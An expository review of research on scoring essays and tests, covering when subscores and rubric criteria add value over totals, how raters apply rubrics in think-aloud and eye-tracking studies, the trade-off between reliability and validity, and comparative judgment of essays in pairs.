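Sinharay and colleagues apply the method to a test for future primary school teachers, with 30 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects. Their example is a candidate they call Mary Poppins, who scored 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4. Her total of 75 was close to the average of 78.6. Predicting her true mathematics score from her mathematics score alone gives 13.1, while using her total gives 18.3. The first prediction suggests that she needs help with mathematics, and the second that she is nearly average.

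| Subject | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | PRMSE from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | .71 | .72 | .80 |
| Mathematics | .85 | .76 | .87 |
| Social studies | .67 | .74 | .79 |
| Science | .72 | .79 | .83 |

Only the mathematics subscore has added value, so Mary should take her low mathematics score seriously. If she had instead done unexpectedly badly in science, her total score would have been a better measure of her science ability than her science subscore, even though the test had 30 science questions.

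The last column shows the benefit of an augmented subscore, which borrows information from the rest of the test. Howard Wainer and colleagues proposed a version in 2000 that gives each of the other subscores its own weight. Haberman's simpler version is a weighted average of the subscore and the total, and it gives Mary a 14.4. The two versions perform almost identically. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (2010), Sinharay found that augmented subscores had added value more often than ordinary ones.

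An augmented subscore is harder to explain, since a candidate may object to a reading score that depends partly on writing. Sinharay and colleagues compare it to car insurance, where the premium reflects more than the customer's own driving record. Some researchers have also questioned whether augmented subscores are valid. They are more accurate on average, but they pull uneven scores towards the candidate's overall level, which can hide a weakness from the candidates who most need to know about it.

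### How often subscores pass

Sinharay's 2010 survey covered 25 tests in use, 16 of which had no subscore that added value over the total score. The other nine averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, and only some of their subscores added value. In a simulation, subscores needed about 20 questions each to add value, and the correlation between them had to be below about .85 after correction for measurement error. The surveyed tests were not a random sample, and test makers often add subscores to a test they designed to measure one overall skill. The survey is good evidence against trusting such subscores, but it doesn't show that subscores would lack value on a test designed to measure separate skills.

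Having many questions isn't enough to give a subscore added value. Sinharay and colleagues describe a fifth-grade reading test with 55 questions on word meaning and 18 on comprehension, where neither subscore has added value. The subscores correlate at about .92 after correction for their reliabilities of .85 and .59, although the uncorrected correlation of .65 makes them look fairly distinct.

*Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) gives a shortcut for estimating the subscore's PRMSE divided by the total's:

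ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × subscore reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test

A ratio above 1 means the subscore has added value. By this formula, a subscore with a reliability of .85 has added value if its corrected correlation with the rest of the test is below about .87. With a reliability of .70, the correlation has to be below about .76.

Experts can also name more skills than a test can distinguish. A committee divided skill with information technology into seven areas for a test called iSkills, but factor analysis found only one factor, so the test reports a single score. A committee writing a rubric could likewise list more criteria than its scores can distinguish.

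### When one rater gives all the scores

The requirement of about 20 questions doesn't carry over directly to rubrics, because a criterion usually gets one rating on a scale with several levels. The usual calculation also assumes that errors on different subscores are unrelated, so any correlation between the observed subscores must come from the true subscores. Ratings can violate this assumption through a halo effect, a problem that multiple-choice questions don't have.

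Suppose a rubric has four criteria, each with an inter-rater reliability of .70, and the true scores on any two criteria correlate at .80. One rater scores all four criteria for every essay.

| Share of the rater's error common to all four criteria | PRMSE from the criterion's own score | PRMSE from the total | Total's PRMSE if the analyst assumes unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .70 | .75 | .75 |
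| A quarter | .70 | .70 | .83 |
| Half | .70 | .65 | .91 |

Shared error doesn't cancel out, so it makes the total a worse predictor. But it also makes the criteria look more alike than they are, so the analyst thinks the total has improved. In the last row, the analyst would drop criterion scores that have added value.

A criterion score can also pass Haberman's test when it shouldn't. Suppose a rater scores five small points under organization, and the analyst estimates the organization score's reliability from the consistency of those five ratings. A halo effect would make the ratings more consistent, so the analyst would overestimate the reliability, and the score could pass only because of that error.

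The solution is to have at least two people rate a sample of essays and correlate one person's organization scores with the other's conventions scores. Multivariate generalizability theory does this systematically by splitting the correlations between criteria into a part due to the writers and a part due to error.

### Testing essay criteria

Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, used this approach on 930 essays from an English test for foreign students. Half the students wrote about whether history and literature matter more than science and mathematics, and the other half wrote about children who spend a lot of time on sports. Each essay received two ratings on each of six criteria. The researchers didn't apply Haberman's test, but it can be calculated from the variances and covariances they published. In this table, "own" is the PRMSE from the criterion's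 own score and "total" is the PRMSE from the sum of all six.

| Criterion | School subjects: own | School subjects: total | Sports: own | Sports: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | .88 | .89 | .86 | .90 |
| Organization | .82 | .89 | .82 | .87 |
| Vocabulary | .91 | .92 | .90 | .89 |
| Sentence variety | .89 | .92 | .89 | .91 |
| Grammar and usage | .85 | .89 | .87 | .88 |
| Mechanics | .83 | .77 | .84 | .81 |

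Only mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation, has added value on both topics. This fits Lai and colleagues' finding that raters could at most separate conventions from everything else. Vocabulary has added value on one topic, but the margin is so small that it could be due to chance. Haberman's method ignores sampling error, a weakness that *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) also notes. Sinharay's *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (2019) shows how to add a significance test.

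With one rating per criterion instead of two, no criterion score is reliable enough to tell more than the total. The reliability of mechanics falls to .70 on the first topic and .73 on the second, while the corresponding values for predicting mechanics from the total are .75 and .78. A weighted average of the mechanics score and the total would reach about .82 and .83, nearly as good as a second rating of mechanics. A school that can't afford a second reader could get much of the same benefit by using this average, but it would first need some essays with two ratings to work out the weights.

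Even a subscore that passes can be a poor guide to strengths and weaknesses, because these depend on the difference between two scores. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what the two skills have in common but keeps most of the error. In Lee and colleagues' data, with two ratings of each, the difference between a writer's vocabulary and mechanics scores has a reliability of about .52 on one topic and .55 on the other, so about half the variation in these differences is error.

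These figures may still be too favourable to the criterion scores. For most essays, different people scored content and language, which limited the halo effect. The researchers also selected many of the essays to cover the full range of quality, which raises reliability. More importantly, each student wrote only one essay, so the figures don't account for luck with the topic.

In *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL® Writing Tasks*, Attali and Sinharay (2015) used e-rater, an automated scoring program that predates AI graders, to compute separate scores for word choice, grammatical conventions, fluency and organization, and content. They then checked whether each score on one essay task predicted the same score on a second essay task better than the total did. The results supported reporting the separate scores, as did those of a companion study, *Automated Trait Scores for GRE Writing Tasks*.

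This is the best evidence here that separate writing scores can be useful, because the scores were tested on another task. But e-rater computes its scores from measured features of the text, such as word length and the rate of grammatical errors, so no general impression of the essay can affect them all. The results therefore don't show that human ratings would pass the same test. They also don't show that e-rater's organization score measures what a teacher means by organization, since a writer's habit of using long words can also carry over from one essay to the next.

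### Reporting the scores anyway

A teacher can reasonably object that Haberman's test doesn't apply when the goal is only to tell a pupil that the paragraphs in this essay are in a confusing order. That comment can be true and useful even if the pupil organizes the next essay well. A mistake also does less harm when the pupil can reread the essay and disagree with the comment than when a college uses a subscore to assign someone to a remedial course.

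The total also can't show which criterion is weakest. Predicting criterion scores from the total assumes that each student is at a similar relative level on every criterion, which is close enough for most students but wrong for those with uneven skills. Lee and colleagues found unusually uneven scores for 11 to 13 percent of students. One group of 14 wrote long, well-developed essays with weak mechanics. They averaged 5.2 out of 6 on the holistic scale but only 2.6 out of 5 for mechanics, so a holistic score alone would have hidden their main problem. Some of these uneven profiles are surely rating error, because the researchers identified them from the same ratings that made them look uneven. A similar group appeared among the students who wrote on the other topic, which makes it less likely that the pattern is entirely noise.

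Sinharay and colleagues are unconvinced by the argument that people find subscores helpful, because unreliable subscores will give some people the right advice and many others the wrong advice. To show this, they divided the mathematics and science questions from the teachers' test into three short forms, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 6,035 people whose science score on the first form was in roughly the bottom quarter, 34 percent scored above the bottom quarter on the second form and 49 percent on the third.

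They also picked out 384 people who had done well in mathematics and badly in science on the first form. Only 68 percent scored higher in mathematics than in science on each of the other forms. Among 373 people with the opposite pattern, about half scored higher in science again. These percentages are hard to interpret by themselves because mathematics scores were higher on average and ties counted as failures. But the experiment does show how often someone relying on a ten-question subscore would study the wrong subject.

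A school could check its own feedback in the same way. Each pupil would write two essays, different raters would score them, and the school would count how often both had the same weakest criterion. With four equally difficult criteria and no real differences between a pupil's skills, this would happen about a quarter of the time by chance.

Evidence from outside the test would help too, but Sinharay and colleagues found very little. Their one exception is an unpublished 1981 analysis of a psychology test, in which subscores were more strongly related to the number of courses people had taken in the relevant subjects than to the number taken in other areas. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that subscores can add only a limited amount to the total when predicting an outside measure, such as later grades. The extra share of variance they explain can't exceed the reliability of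 the part of them that the total doesn't predict. That limit is low if the criteria are nearly identical or the ratings are poor.

The most direct evidence for separate criterion scores would be that accurate ones help students improve. *Modeling Writing Traits in a Formative Essay Corpus* reports that students' grammar, usage and spelling improved between drafts after feedback from Criterion, an online writing service. But the students may have improved because they revised, or because the service pointed out particular errors, whether or not its subscores were accurate. A better experiment would randomly give some students their real criterion scores and others scores predicted from their totals. If both groups improved equally, the separate ratings would not have been worth the extra marking.

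## What raters do when they apply a rubric

A low score for organization helps a pupil only if the rater judged the organization, and researchers can't tell whether this happened from the scores alone. They have therefore tried to observe raters at work, mostly by asking them to think aloud while they read and score an essay. The researchers record and transcribe what the raters say, divide the transcript into short units, and code each unit, for example as rereading a sentence, commenting on spelling or choosing between two scores. The coded transcripts show what raters mention, in what order, and when they settle on a score.

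### What raters notice anyway

*Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks* (Cumming, Kantor and Powers, 2001) reports a study for the TOEFL English examination in which ten experienced assessors of English as a second language thought aloud while rating 60 essays. Seven experienced assessors of native speakers' writing then did the same with 40 of those essays. The researchers identified 35 kinds of decision-making behaviour and found that both groups used much the same ones in similar proportions.

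Lumley (2002) points out in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* that this line of research identifies the criteria raters choose for themselves. The research doesn't show how they apply a scale that someone else wrote, but it is still a useful baseline. If experienced raters tend to notice content, organization and grammar without a rubric, a rater who mentions them isn't necessarily following one. The influence of a rubric is easier to see when its wording conflicts with what the rater would otherwise have done.

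Some early studies looked at raters who shared a holistic scale. According to Lumley, Vaughan found in 1991 that raters fell back on their own styles of judging when an essay did not fit the criteria. Huot, who compared expert and novice raters, worried that scoring might replace a personal reading with negotiated principles, but in 1993 his raters' varied reactions reassured him that it had not.

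Wolfe, in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, grouped raters by how often they gave the same scores as others. The raters with higher agreement made their decisions differently from the rest and considered different aspects of the essays. Their higher agreement doesn't prove that they read better, since raters can also agree by taking the same shortcut.

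### When the wording does not fit the essay

Lumley studied an English test that the Australian government used to decide visas for asylum applicants. Its analytic rubric had four criteria, each scored from 0 to 5: task fulfilment, conventions of presentation, cohesion and organization, and grammar. From 65 accredited raters, he chose four with long teaching experience and a record of consistent scoring. They thought aloud while rating 24 texts, two by each of 12 candidates.

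All four raters worked in roughly the same way. They read the text and formed an overall impression, scored each criterion while rereading parts of the text, and sometimes reviewed the scores at the end. No rater skipped a criterion. Lumley judged that 89 percent of the 3,747 comments they made during scoring related to features named in the rubric, which suggests that the rubric worked as its designers intended.

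Lumley's 90 percent for task fulfilment is a bit high because it includes remarks in which raters only read from the text or named the criterion they were about to score. Without these, the share is 81 percent. That still includes the 19 percent of all comments that were about the criterion as a whole, so only 62 percent were specifically about relevance, clarity or vocabulary, the three things the criterion's descriptions cover.

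Raters had difficulty scoring two responses to a task that asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition. The two candidates instead argued that they deserved to win it. Their English was mostly understandable, but the rubric combined relevance and clarity in one score and had no instructions for scoring a text that had only one of them.

| Rater | First text, task fulfilment | Second text, task fulfilment |
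|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, because it did not answer the question | 1, for the same reason, though this seemed harsh to her |
| 2 | 2, because it did not answer the question | 3, apparently because it was longer |
| 3 | No comment on relevance, only on clarity | No comment on relevance, only on clarity |
| 4 | No problem with relevance | 2, because it was not relevant enough |

The test designers had anticipated disputes about relevance, so they had discussed the issue in training and given raters notes that encouraged tolerance. Rater 2 looked up these notes while scoring the second text, read aloud that anything related to the topic was acceptable, and marked the text down anyway. She also compared it with the previous candidate's text, which was not part of the rubric.

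Lumley doubts that better wording or training could remove such conflicts, because any scale has to simplify. This seems partly right. Separate scores for relevance and clarity would have spared raters from choosing between the two, but raters could still have disagreed about whether an argument for winning a house was relevant.

In another case, rater 3 scored a very short text that seemed to fit the level 4 description for task fulfilment. The rubric didn't mention length or the number of ideas, but she felt that a 4 should have "more in it" and looked for somewhere to take off marks. She considered a 3 for organization, then decided it wasn't bad. She gave conventions a 4, then lowered it to a 3 because of a couple of spelling errors. Her final scores were two 4s and two 3s. A candidate who saw these scores might have practised spelling, although the problem was that the text was too short.

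Raters also tended to look for features they could point to. When scoring cohesion, three of the four noticed that a text lacked linking words, although the rubric described only how well writers used them. Rater 3 thought the ideas in one such text flowed well but still felt the writer should have joined the sentences. Lumley suggests that raters look for conjunctions because they have to justify a score for cohesion, and much of what makes a text coherent is hard to point to.

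Lumley concludes that raters form a complex impression of a text and then use the rubric's wording to express and justify a score. The evidence is good for the problem cases, but he chose the texts because their earlier scores had been surprising, so such cases were probably more common than in ordinary marking. Even on these texts, correlations between pairs of raters' scores ranged from .71 to .91.

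The contrast between impression and rubric may also be overstated. These raters had used the rubric for at least two years and had practised on sample texts. When rater 3 felt that a short text was not a 4, she may have been comparing it with all the 4s she had seen. If so, the scoring system had shaped her impression, even though nothing in the written descriptions matched that impression.

### Whether the type of rubric changes the process

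In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (2007), Khaled Barkaoui had four teachers in Tunisia score 24 essays silently and two sets of four essays while thinking aloud, first with a holistic scale and then with an analytic one. The teachers went about rating in similar ways with both scales, but they agreed with each other more when using the holistic one, as Çetin's novices did. Four teachers are too few to generalize from, and because they all used the holistic scale first, practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

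In Barkaoui's larger study, *Variability in ESL essay rating processes* (2010), 11 novice and 14 experienced raters each thought aloud while scoring 12 essays both holistically and on five separate criteria, such as argumentation and linguistic accuracy. The type of scale affected what raters did more than their experience did. They referred to the scale more often and paid attention to all its criteria when scoring analytically, but referred more to the essay itself when scoring holistically. The type of scale also affected novices more than experienced raters.

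The two results are compatible. Raters may do the same kinds of things with either scale, such as rereading and comparing scores, but spend more time on the criteria when they have to score each one. Part of the 2010 result follows from the task, since a rater who has to enter a score for organization will almost certainly mention organization. Requiring separate scores still helps ensure that raters don't forget a criterion, but the mentions don't show how carefully they judged each one.

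Novices may rely on the rubric more because they have less experience. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a 2011 study by Joe and colleagues in which eight faculty experts and eight undergraduates scored speeches using an analytic rubric with 39 features. At first, the undergraduates attended to the features more consistently than the experts did. But following a rubric closely does not guarantee good scoring. In the veterinary study, novices gave much less reliable checklist scores than experienced examiners did.

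### What thinking aloud changes and leaves out

Think-aloud studies can mislead because speaking may change how raters score, and raters may not mention everything that affects their scores. Barkaoui (2011) tested for both problems in *Think-aloud protocols in research on essay rating*. Using each of two scales, one holistic and one analytic, 25 raters scored 12 essays silently and another 12 while thinking aloud. He compared the silent and think-aloud scores, then interviewed the raters.

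Raters who scored severely in silence usually also scored severely while speaking, with a correlation of .83. But 10 of the 50 combinations of rater and condition that Barkaoui tested showed a statistically significant shift in severity, when only two or three would be expected by chance at the 5 percent level. Raters were also slightly less consistent when speaking. However, they always scored silently first, and the essays in the two conditions were different, so speaking may not have caused all of these changes.

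Nineteen of the 25 raters said that thinking aloud had not affected their scores, but 14 said it slowed them down, seven said it made them less confident, and five said they explained and justified their scores more than usual. Seven seemed to be talking to an audience, although Barkaoui had told them to talk as if to themselves.

This matters for Lumley's conclusion because some of the justifying he heard may come from the method. People who have to speak aloud for a researcher may produce justifications they wouldn't otherwise need. But a desire to please the researcher probably doesn't explain everything, since his raters also complained about the rubric and admitted they couldn't explain why a text was not a 4.

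Barkaoui suggests that reading aloud makes raters better at noticing details but worse at understanding the essay as a whole. Think-aloud studies could therefore make holistic raters seem more concerned with small, separate faults than they normally are.

Nine of the 25 raters said they had been unable to put all their thoughts into words, and six of the nine were experienced. The groups are so small that the difference between novices and experienced raters could be chance, but it is plausible. Someone who has marked thousands of essays may register poor grammar without forming a sentence about it. If an experienced rater mentions grammar less than a novice does, we can't conclude that grammar affects the experienced rater's score less. Lumley, in *Assessing second language writing*, also advises caution in interpreting think-aloud results.

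### Evidence that does not depend on speech

Ballard avoided these problems by recording raters' eye movements. She trained 31 novices on an analytic rubric and had them score 20 essays. Five weeks later they scored the same essays with the rubric's categories in reverse order. Half the raters started with each version, so practice alone couldn't explain a difference between the versions.

A category's position affected how much attention raters gave it, how severely they scored it, how important they thought it was, and how many of its descriptions they could remember. The effects were strongest for the categories at the far left and far right. The first category also influenced how severely raters scored the later ones, a form of illusory halo.

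This is better causal evidence than a set of transcripts because Ballard changed only the order of the criteria. It shows that a rubric's layout can influence novice raters even when its wording stays the same. Ballard suggests starting the rubric with the criteria that raters tend to neglect. But eye movements can't show how a rater uses what they see. A rater may look at a description for a long time because it is important or because it is confusing, and an experienced rater may not look at it at all because they know it by heart.

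*Examiners' use of rubric criteria for grading bachelor theses* (Haagsman et al., 2021) analyzed completed rubrics for 318 biology theses that 202 examiners had graded at Utrecht University. The examiners rated each thesis on 13 criteria but had no formula for turning these ratings into a grade, though the rubric highlighted scientific quality and professional attitude as important.

| Criterion | Share of variation in grades it predicts |
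|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 62% |
| Structure | 58% |
| Professional attitude | 53% |
| Spelling and grammar | 24% |
| Title | 23% |

These shares add up to far more than 100 percent, so they overlap and aren't the weights that examiners gave each criterion. The two highlighted criteria were among the best predictors, as we would expect if examiners followed the instruction. But scientists might have cared most about scientific quality anyway, and no group of examiners used a rubric without the highlighting. Structure, which the rubric did not highlight, predicted grades better than professional attitude did.

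No thesis received an excellent grade if its structure or the student's professional attitude was only "sufficient" or worse. Examiners may therefore have treated these two criteria as minimum requirements, although nobody had told them to. Or examiners who had already decided on an excellent grade may have gone back and ticked "good" for both. Haagsman and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether examiners used the rubric to reach a grade or to justify one they already had in mind, the same problem as in the British study of examination marks.

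Experiments that change the essay could separate these explanations. If researchers shortened a text without harming its spelling and the spelling score fell, that score would partly measure length. Rezaei and Lovorn came close to such a test with an essay that cited no sources. Raters still gave it more than half the points available for citing sources, so including a criterion in a rubric doesn't guarantee that raters will check for it.

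### What the written rubric controls

A rubric's strongest effect is on which topics raters consider. Lumley's raters scored every criterion methodically, and Barkaoui's covered more of the criteria when they had to score each one. If a school worries that teachers forget to consider argument, a separate line for it in the rubric should therefore help.

The rubric's wording has much less influence on which level a rater chooses. When a description only partly fits an essay, raters have to decide which part matters most, and they may compare the essay with earlier ones or consider qualities the rubric doesn't mention. Sample essays with agreed scores probably help more than longer descriptions, because they show where one level ends and the next begins. Raters could also flag essays the rubric doesn't fit. If several raters want to mark down short texts, for instance, the designers can add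 a criterion for the amount of content or tell raters to ignore length.

A rubric has some value even when a rater uses it only to justify a score already decided on, because it gives the rater a reason to state, which a student or a second rater can check against the work. If rater 3 had to defend a 3 for conventions, a colleague could point out that the text had only a couple of spelling errors. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) asked 29 chemistry instructors to grade students' exam answers without a rubric. In 41 percent of cases, the instructors graded without writing out any scheme for the points, and several couldn't explain their scores afterwards. One reported splitting six points evenly between a diagram and the rest of the answer, but the scores did not fit this split.

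## Why more reliable scoring can be less valid

Three of Lumley's four raters looked for linking words when they scored cohesion. A school could turn this habit into a rule and give one point for each linking word, up to five. Raters would then agree almost perfectly, because anyone can count "however" and "therefore". But a pupil could score high by scattering such words at random, while an essay whose ideas follow clearly without them would score low. The scores would be more reliable but probably less valid than a rater's judgment of how well the essay holds together.

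### How reliability limits validity

One way to check validity is to correlate the scores with an outside measure of the same skill, such as marks on essays that the pupils write later in the year. If the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated, classical test theory gives:

observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outside measure)

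Random errors increase the variance of each set of scores without making the two sets rise and fall together, so they weaken the correlation. The true scores can't correlate above 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of .70 and .80, for example, the limit is about .75.

Brown (2007), in *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability*, writes that scores cannot logically be more valid than they are reliable. This is too strict as a statement about correlations, because a score with a reliability of .49 could correlate at .70 with a perfectly reliable outside measure.

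High reliability only raises the limit. A true score still includes anything that all the raters wrongly reward. Suppose a checklist is more reliable than a holistic scale, but its true scores are less closely related to writing ability:

| | Checklist | Holistic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater's score | .85 | .70 |
| Correlation of true scores with writing ability | .70 | .90 |
| Correlation of one rater's score with writing ability | .70 × √.85 = .65 | .90 × √.70 = .75 |
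| The same for the average of two raters | .67 | .82 |
| Limit with very many raters | .70 | .90 |

The less reliable method is more valid here, and a second rater helps it more. A school can increase reliability by adding raters, but no number of raters will make the checklist measure something it leaves out. With a single rater, the checklist would be the better choice if its true scores correlated with writing ability at more than about .82. The formula follows from its assumptions, but only research can show what these numbers are for a real rubric.

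### The attenuation paradox

Making a test more reliable can also directly make it less valid. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954, though *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) credits Harold Gulliksen with recognizing it in 1945. In 1946, Ledyard Tucker analyzed it with a model in which a person's chance of passing an item depends on their skill. The figures below come from a model of this kind, assuming that skill is normally distributed and that the test has ten yes-or-no items, each passed by half the pupils.

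| Correlation between items | Reliability of the total | Correlation of the total with skill |
|---|---|---|
| .16 | .66 | .81 |
| .33 | .83 | .89 |
| .44 | .89 | .90 |
| .72 | .96 | .88 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | .80 |

At first, the total improves as the items become more closely related, because each item contains less noise. Eventually the items repeat each other. In the last row, everyone who passes one item passes them all, so the only possible totals are 0 and 10. Those totals are perfectly reliable, but they don't separate good pupils from excellent ones.

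Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that a curvilinear correlation should replace the ordinary one as the measure for this problem. The paradox still occurred after this change, though over a smaller range, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. He also argued that the basic question is how well a test supports a particular decision about a particular person. If a school only needs to know who passes, a test that sorts pupils into two groups at the pass mark is ideal.

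Test designers mostly carried on as before. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* reports that Tucker accepted the paradox in theory but thought it safer for item reliabilities to be too high than too low. Gulliksen left the paradox out of his 1950 textbook.

Rubrics may be more prone to the problem than multiple-choice tests, because one rater's scores on different criteria often correlate at .60 or higher. Several levels per criterion help, but the old Western Australian rubric still sorted most pupils into three groups. In one large high school, about 40 percent of students scored between 25 and 29 out of 60. Humphry and Heldsinger note that rating patterns like these inflate apparent reliability, so the old rubric's slightly higher internal consistency doesn't show that it was better than the new one.

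### Agreeing on the wrong thing

The rule about linking words measures the wrong thing, which is a different problem from the attenuation paradox, where items are too similar. Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out part of the skill, such as putting ideas in a sensible order. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score depends on something outside the skill, such as a writer's habit of using "therefore". Neither necessarily reduces agreement between raters.

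Rubric designers who want raters to agree have a reason to choose criteria that are easy to observe. *Scoring Rubrics for Performance Tests*, which draws lessons from job tests in the American military, recommends anchoring scores to observable criteria. This is sensible when the visible steps are most of the job, as they may be in assembling a machine, but riskier when the skill depends partly on judgment. The low checklist scores of experienced physicians may be an example of this risk.

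Narrow criteria don't always produce agreement, either. In the German essay study, single yes-or-no criteria were less reliable than the holistic scale. A school that splits a skill into narrow criteria can therefore lose validity without gaining reliability.

Messick also asked in a 1994 article how we can know that scoring criteria "capture the fully functioning complex skill". He asked this about holistic and primary-trait scoring as well as analytic scoring, though defenders of holistic scoring sometimes treat it as a problem only for analytic rubrics. Holistic raters could agree because they all prefer long essays, for example. Messick didn't want to give up reliability either. He wrote in *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Performance Assessment* (1994) that performance assessments have to be justified by their validity, reliability, comparability and fairness.

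### Discussion instead of independent scores

Pamela Moss proposed a different way to reach a judgment in a 1994 article, "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" Expert readers would study all of a person's work, interpret it, and discuss their disagreements until they approached a consensus. *Theory Under Construction*, a chapter on the theory of writing assessment, describes how she compared this process to hiring and tenure decisions. Universities don't usually make those decisions by having one stranger score a candidate's teaching and another score the research, then adding the scores.

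In 1996, Moss argued that when teachers submit portfolios as evidence of their skill, readers who know the whole portfolio might reach a fairer and more valid decision. Under conventional scoring, readers score each entry without seeing the others, which keeps one impression from influencing every score. But a lesson plan that looks weak by itself might make sense to someone who has read the teacher's explanation of it. Moss wanted to add this method to conventional ones and did not want to abolish reliability.

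Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky tried to combine the two approaches while developing a certification procedure for English teachers. Judges wrote interpretive summaries of each teacher's work. Because the programme also needed reliable numbers, Delandshere and Petrosky made rubrics to turn the summaries into scores. They found this process "contrived, somewhat arbitrary, and overly reductionist". Their experience is a good reason to give teachers the written summaries as feedback, but it doesn't show that certification decisions based on the summaries alone would have been more accurate.

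Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, answers that it depends on what Moss's question means by reliability. There can be validity without particular statistics, such as correlations between raters, but not without credible evidence for the conclusion. Someone who accepts misleading evidence without question can reach the right conclusion only by luck.

Moss's method can meet this demand, but agreement within a panel isn't enough, because one confident member may persuade the others. A school could give the same portfolios to two panels that don't communicate and see how often they reach the same decision. If the panels often disagree, a teacher's certification depends on which panel reads the portfolio, even if both panels discussed it thoughtfully.

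### Whether consistency is fairness

Edward White, a writing assessment specialist whom Brown quotes, called reliability a test's "simple fairness". Brown's data from a placement examination at the University of Hawai‘i show why. The 6,875 students each wrote two essays, and at least two readers scored each essay. Students needed 10 points out of 20 to enter the regular composition course without an extra tutorial. The standard error was about 1.26 points. If errors are normally distributed, a student with a true score of 10.5 has about a one in five chance of getting 9 or lower and having to take the tutorial.

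Brian Huot and Michael Williamson object that consistency is only one part of fairness. If every rater marks down a pupil for harmless features of a regional dialect, the scores are consistent but unfair. This is a good argument that reliability isn't enough, but inconsistent scoring is still unfair to the student in Hawai‘i who was assigned to the tutorial by bad luck.

White himself thought that different judgments of an essay could bring readers closer to an accurate evaluation than simple agreement would. This is compatible with his view of fairness if several readers judge every essay independently and the school averages their scores. Each pupil then benefits from several points of view instead of depending on one reader's taste. Training all the readers to ignore the same quality would raise agreement but lose this benefit.

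### Whether criteria can be fixed in advance

Royce Sadler made a more basic objection to analytic rubrics in 2009. *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?* (Sievers, 2023) explains his view that the qualities that matter can differ between pieces of work, and that a rater may notice them only while reading. A list of criteria written in advance, with a fixed rule for adding them up, may leave these qualities out. For example, a joke might improve one essay about school hours but weaken another, so no fixed number of points for humour would be right for both.

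If the relevant qualities vary without limit, a fixed list can miss something. How much it misses in ordinary marking is an empirical question. Most essays by thirteen-year-olds may differ mainly in qualities that any teacher could list beforehand. If so, the total will be nearly right even if the list is incomplete.

But when raters can add criteria as they read, one pupil may lose marks for something the rater never considered in another pupil's essay, and neither pupil could have known about it in advance. Humphry and Heldsinger's rubrics contain a compromise. Raters scored the separate criteria but also gave an "on-balance judgement", because an essay as a whole might be better than the sum of its parts. This judgement was worth 7 of the 60 points in the old rubric and 6 of the 42 in the new one. It let unexpected qualities affect the score, but it could also give the rater's general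 impression another way to affect the total.

### Comparing essays in pairs

Comparative judgment is meant to make holistic scoring more reliable without detailed criteria. Judges see two essays at a time and say which is better. The method is based on a 1927 theory by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who held that people compare two things more reliably than they judge one alone. A harsh judge and a lenient one can also give the same answer, since neither has to assign a score.

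Researchers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each essay a quality value. If essay A has value *a* and essay B has value *b*, then:

chance that A beats B = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))

Two equal essays each win half the time. An essay that is one unit better wins 73 percent of the time, and one that is two units better wins 88 percent. A computer finds the values that make the judges' choices most likely. Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, and B beats C in three of four. Each gap is about 1.1 units, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

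The usual reliability statistic is called scale separation reliability:

(variance of the estimated values − average error variance) ÷ variance of the estimated values

Sievers reports that in a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues, an average of 13 comparisons per piece of work was associated with a reliability of .70, and 26 to 37 comparisons with .90. The number of judges made no significant difference. For 30 essays, 13 comparisons each means 195 comparisons, because every comparison involves two essays. That is a lot of reading for a reliability that one trained holistic rater in the German study nearly reached alone.

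Sievers's experiment shows that the usual statistics can easily mislead. She had 135 first-year psychology students judge 30 short essays by one of three methods.

| | Analytic | Holistic | Comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 44 | 48 | 43 |
| Average time per rater | 51 minutes | 32 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Reported reliability | .39 | .45 | .95 |

Sievers acknowledges that the reliability coefficients are not directly comparable. The .39 for analytic scoring and .45 for holistic scoring are the reliabilities of one rater's scores, while the .95 for comparative judgment is for the combined choices of all 43 judges, with each essay appearing in about 86 comparisons. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of all 44 analytic raters would have a reliability of about .97, and the average of all 48 holistic raters about .98. The holistic group also spent less time in total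 than the judges. Her data do not show that comparing essays was more reliable for the same amount of work.

Other studies disagree about the method's reliability. Sievers cites two in secondary schools that found it more reliable than holistic scoring and one, by Han, that found it less reliable than analytic scoring. She also notes that Thurstone worked mostly with things people can judge quickly, such as short statements, and thought his law was harder to apply to very different items. Two long essays with different strengths are harder to compare than two short statements.

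Some systems save work through adaptive pairing, which matches essays that seem close in quality. Tom Bramley used simulations to show that this can inflate the reported reliability. If all the essays were equally good and the judges chose at random, some essays would still win their first few comparisons by luck, and the system would then match them with other lucky winners. They would rarely be compared with the unlucky essays again, so there would be little evidence that the two groups were equally good. The estimated values would spread out, and the reliability formula would count much of this spread as real differences in quality. Sievers's software chose pairs at random, so adaptive pairing doesn't explain her reliability of .95. A school that uses an adaptive system should have a second group of judges repeat the exercise independently and correlate the two sets of results.

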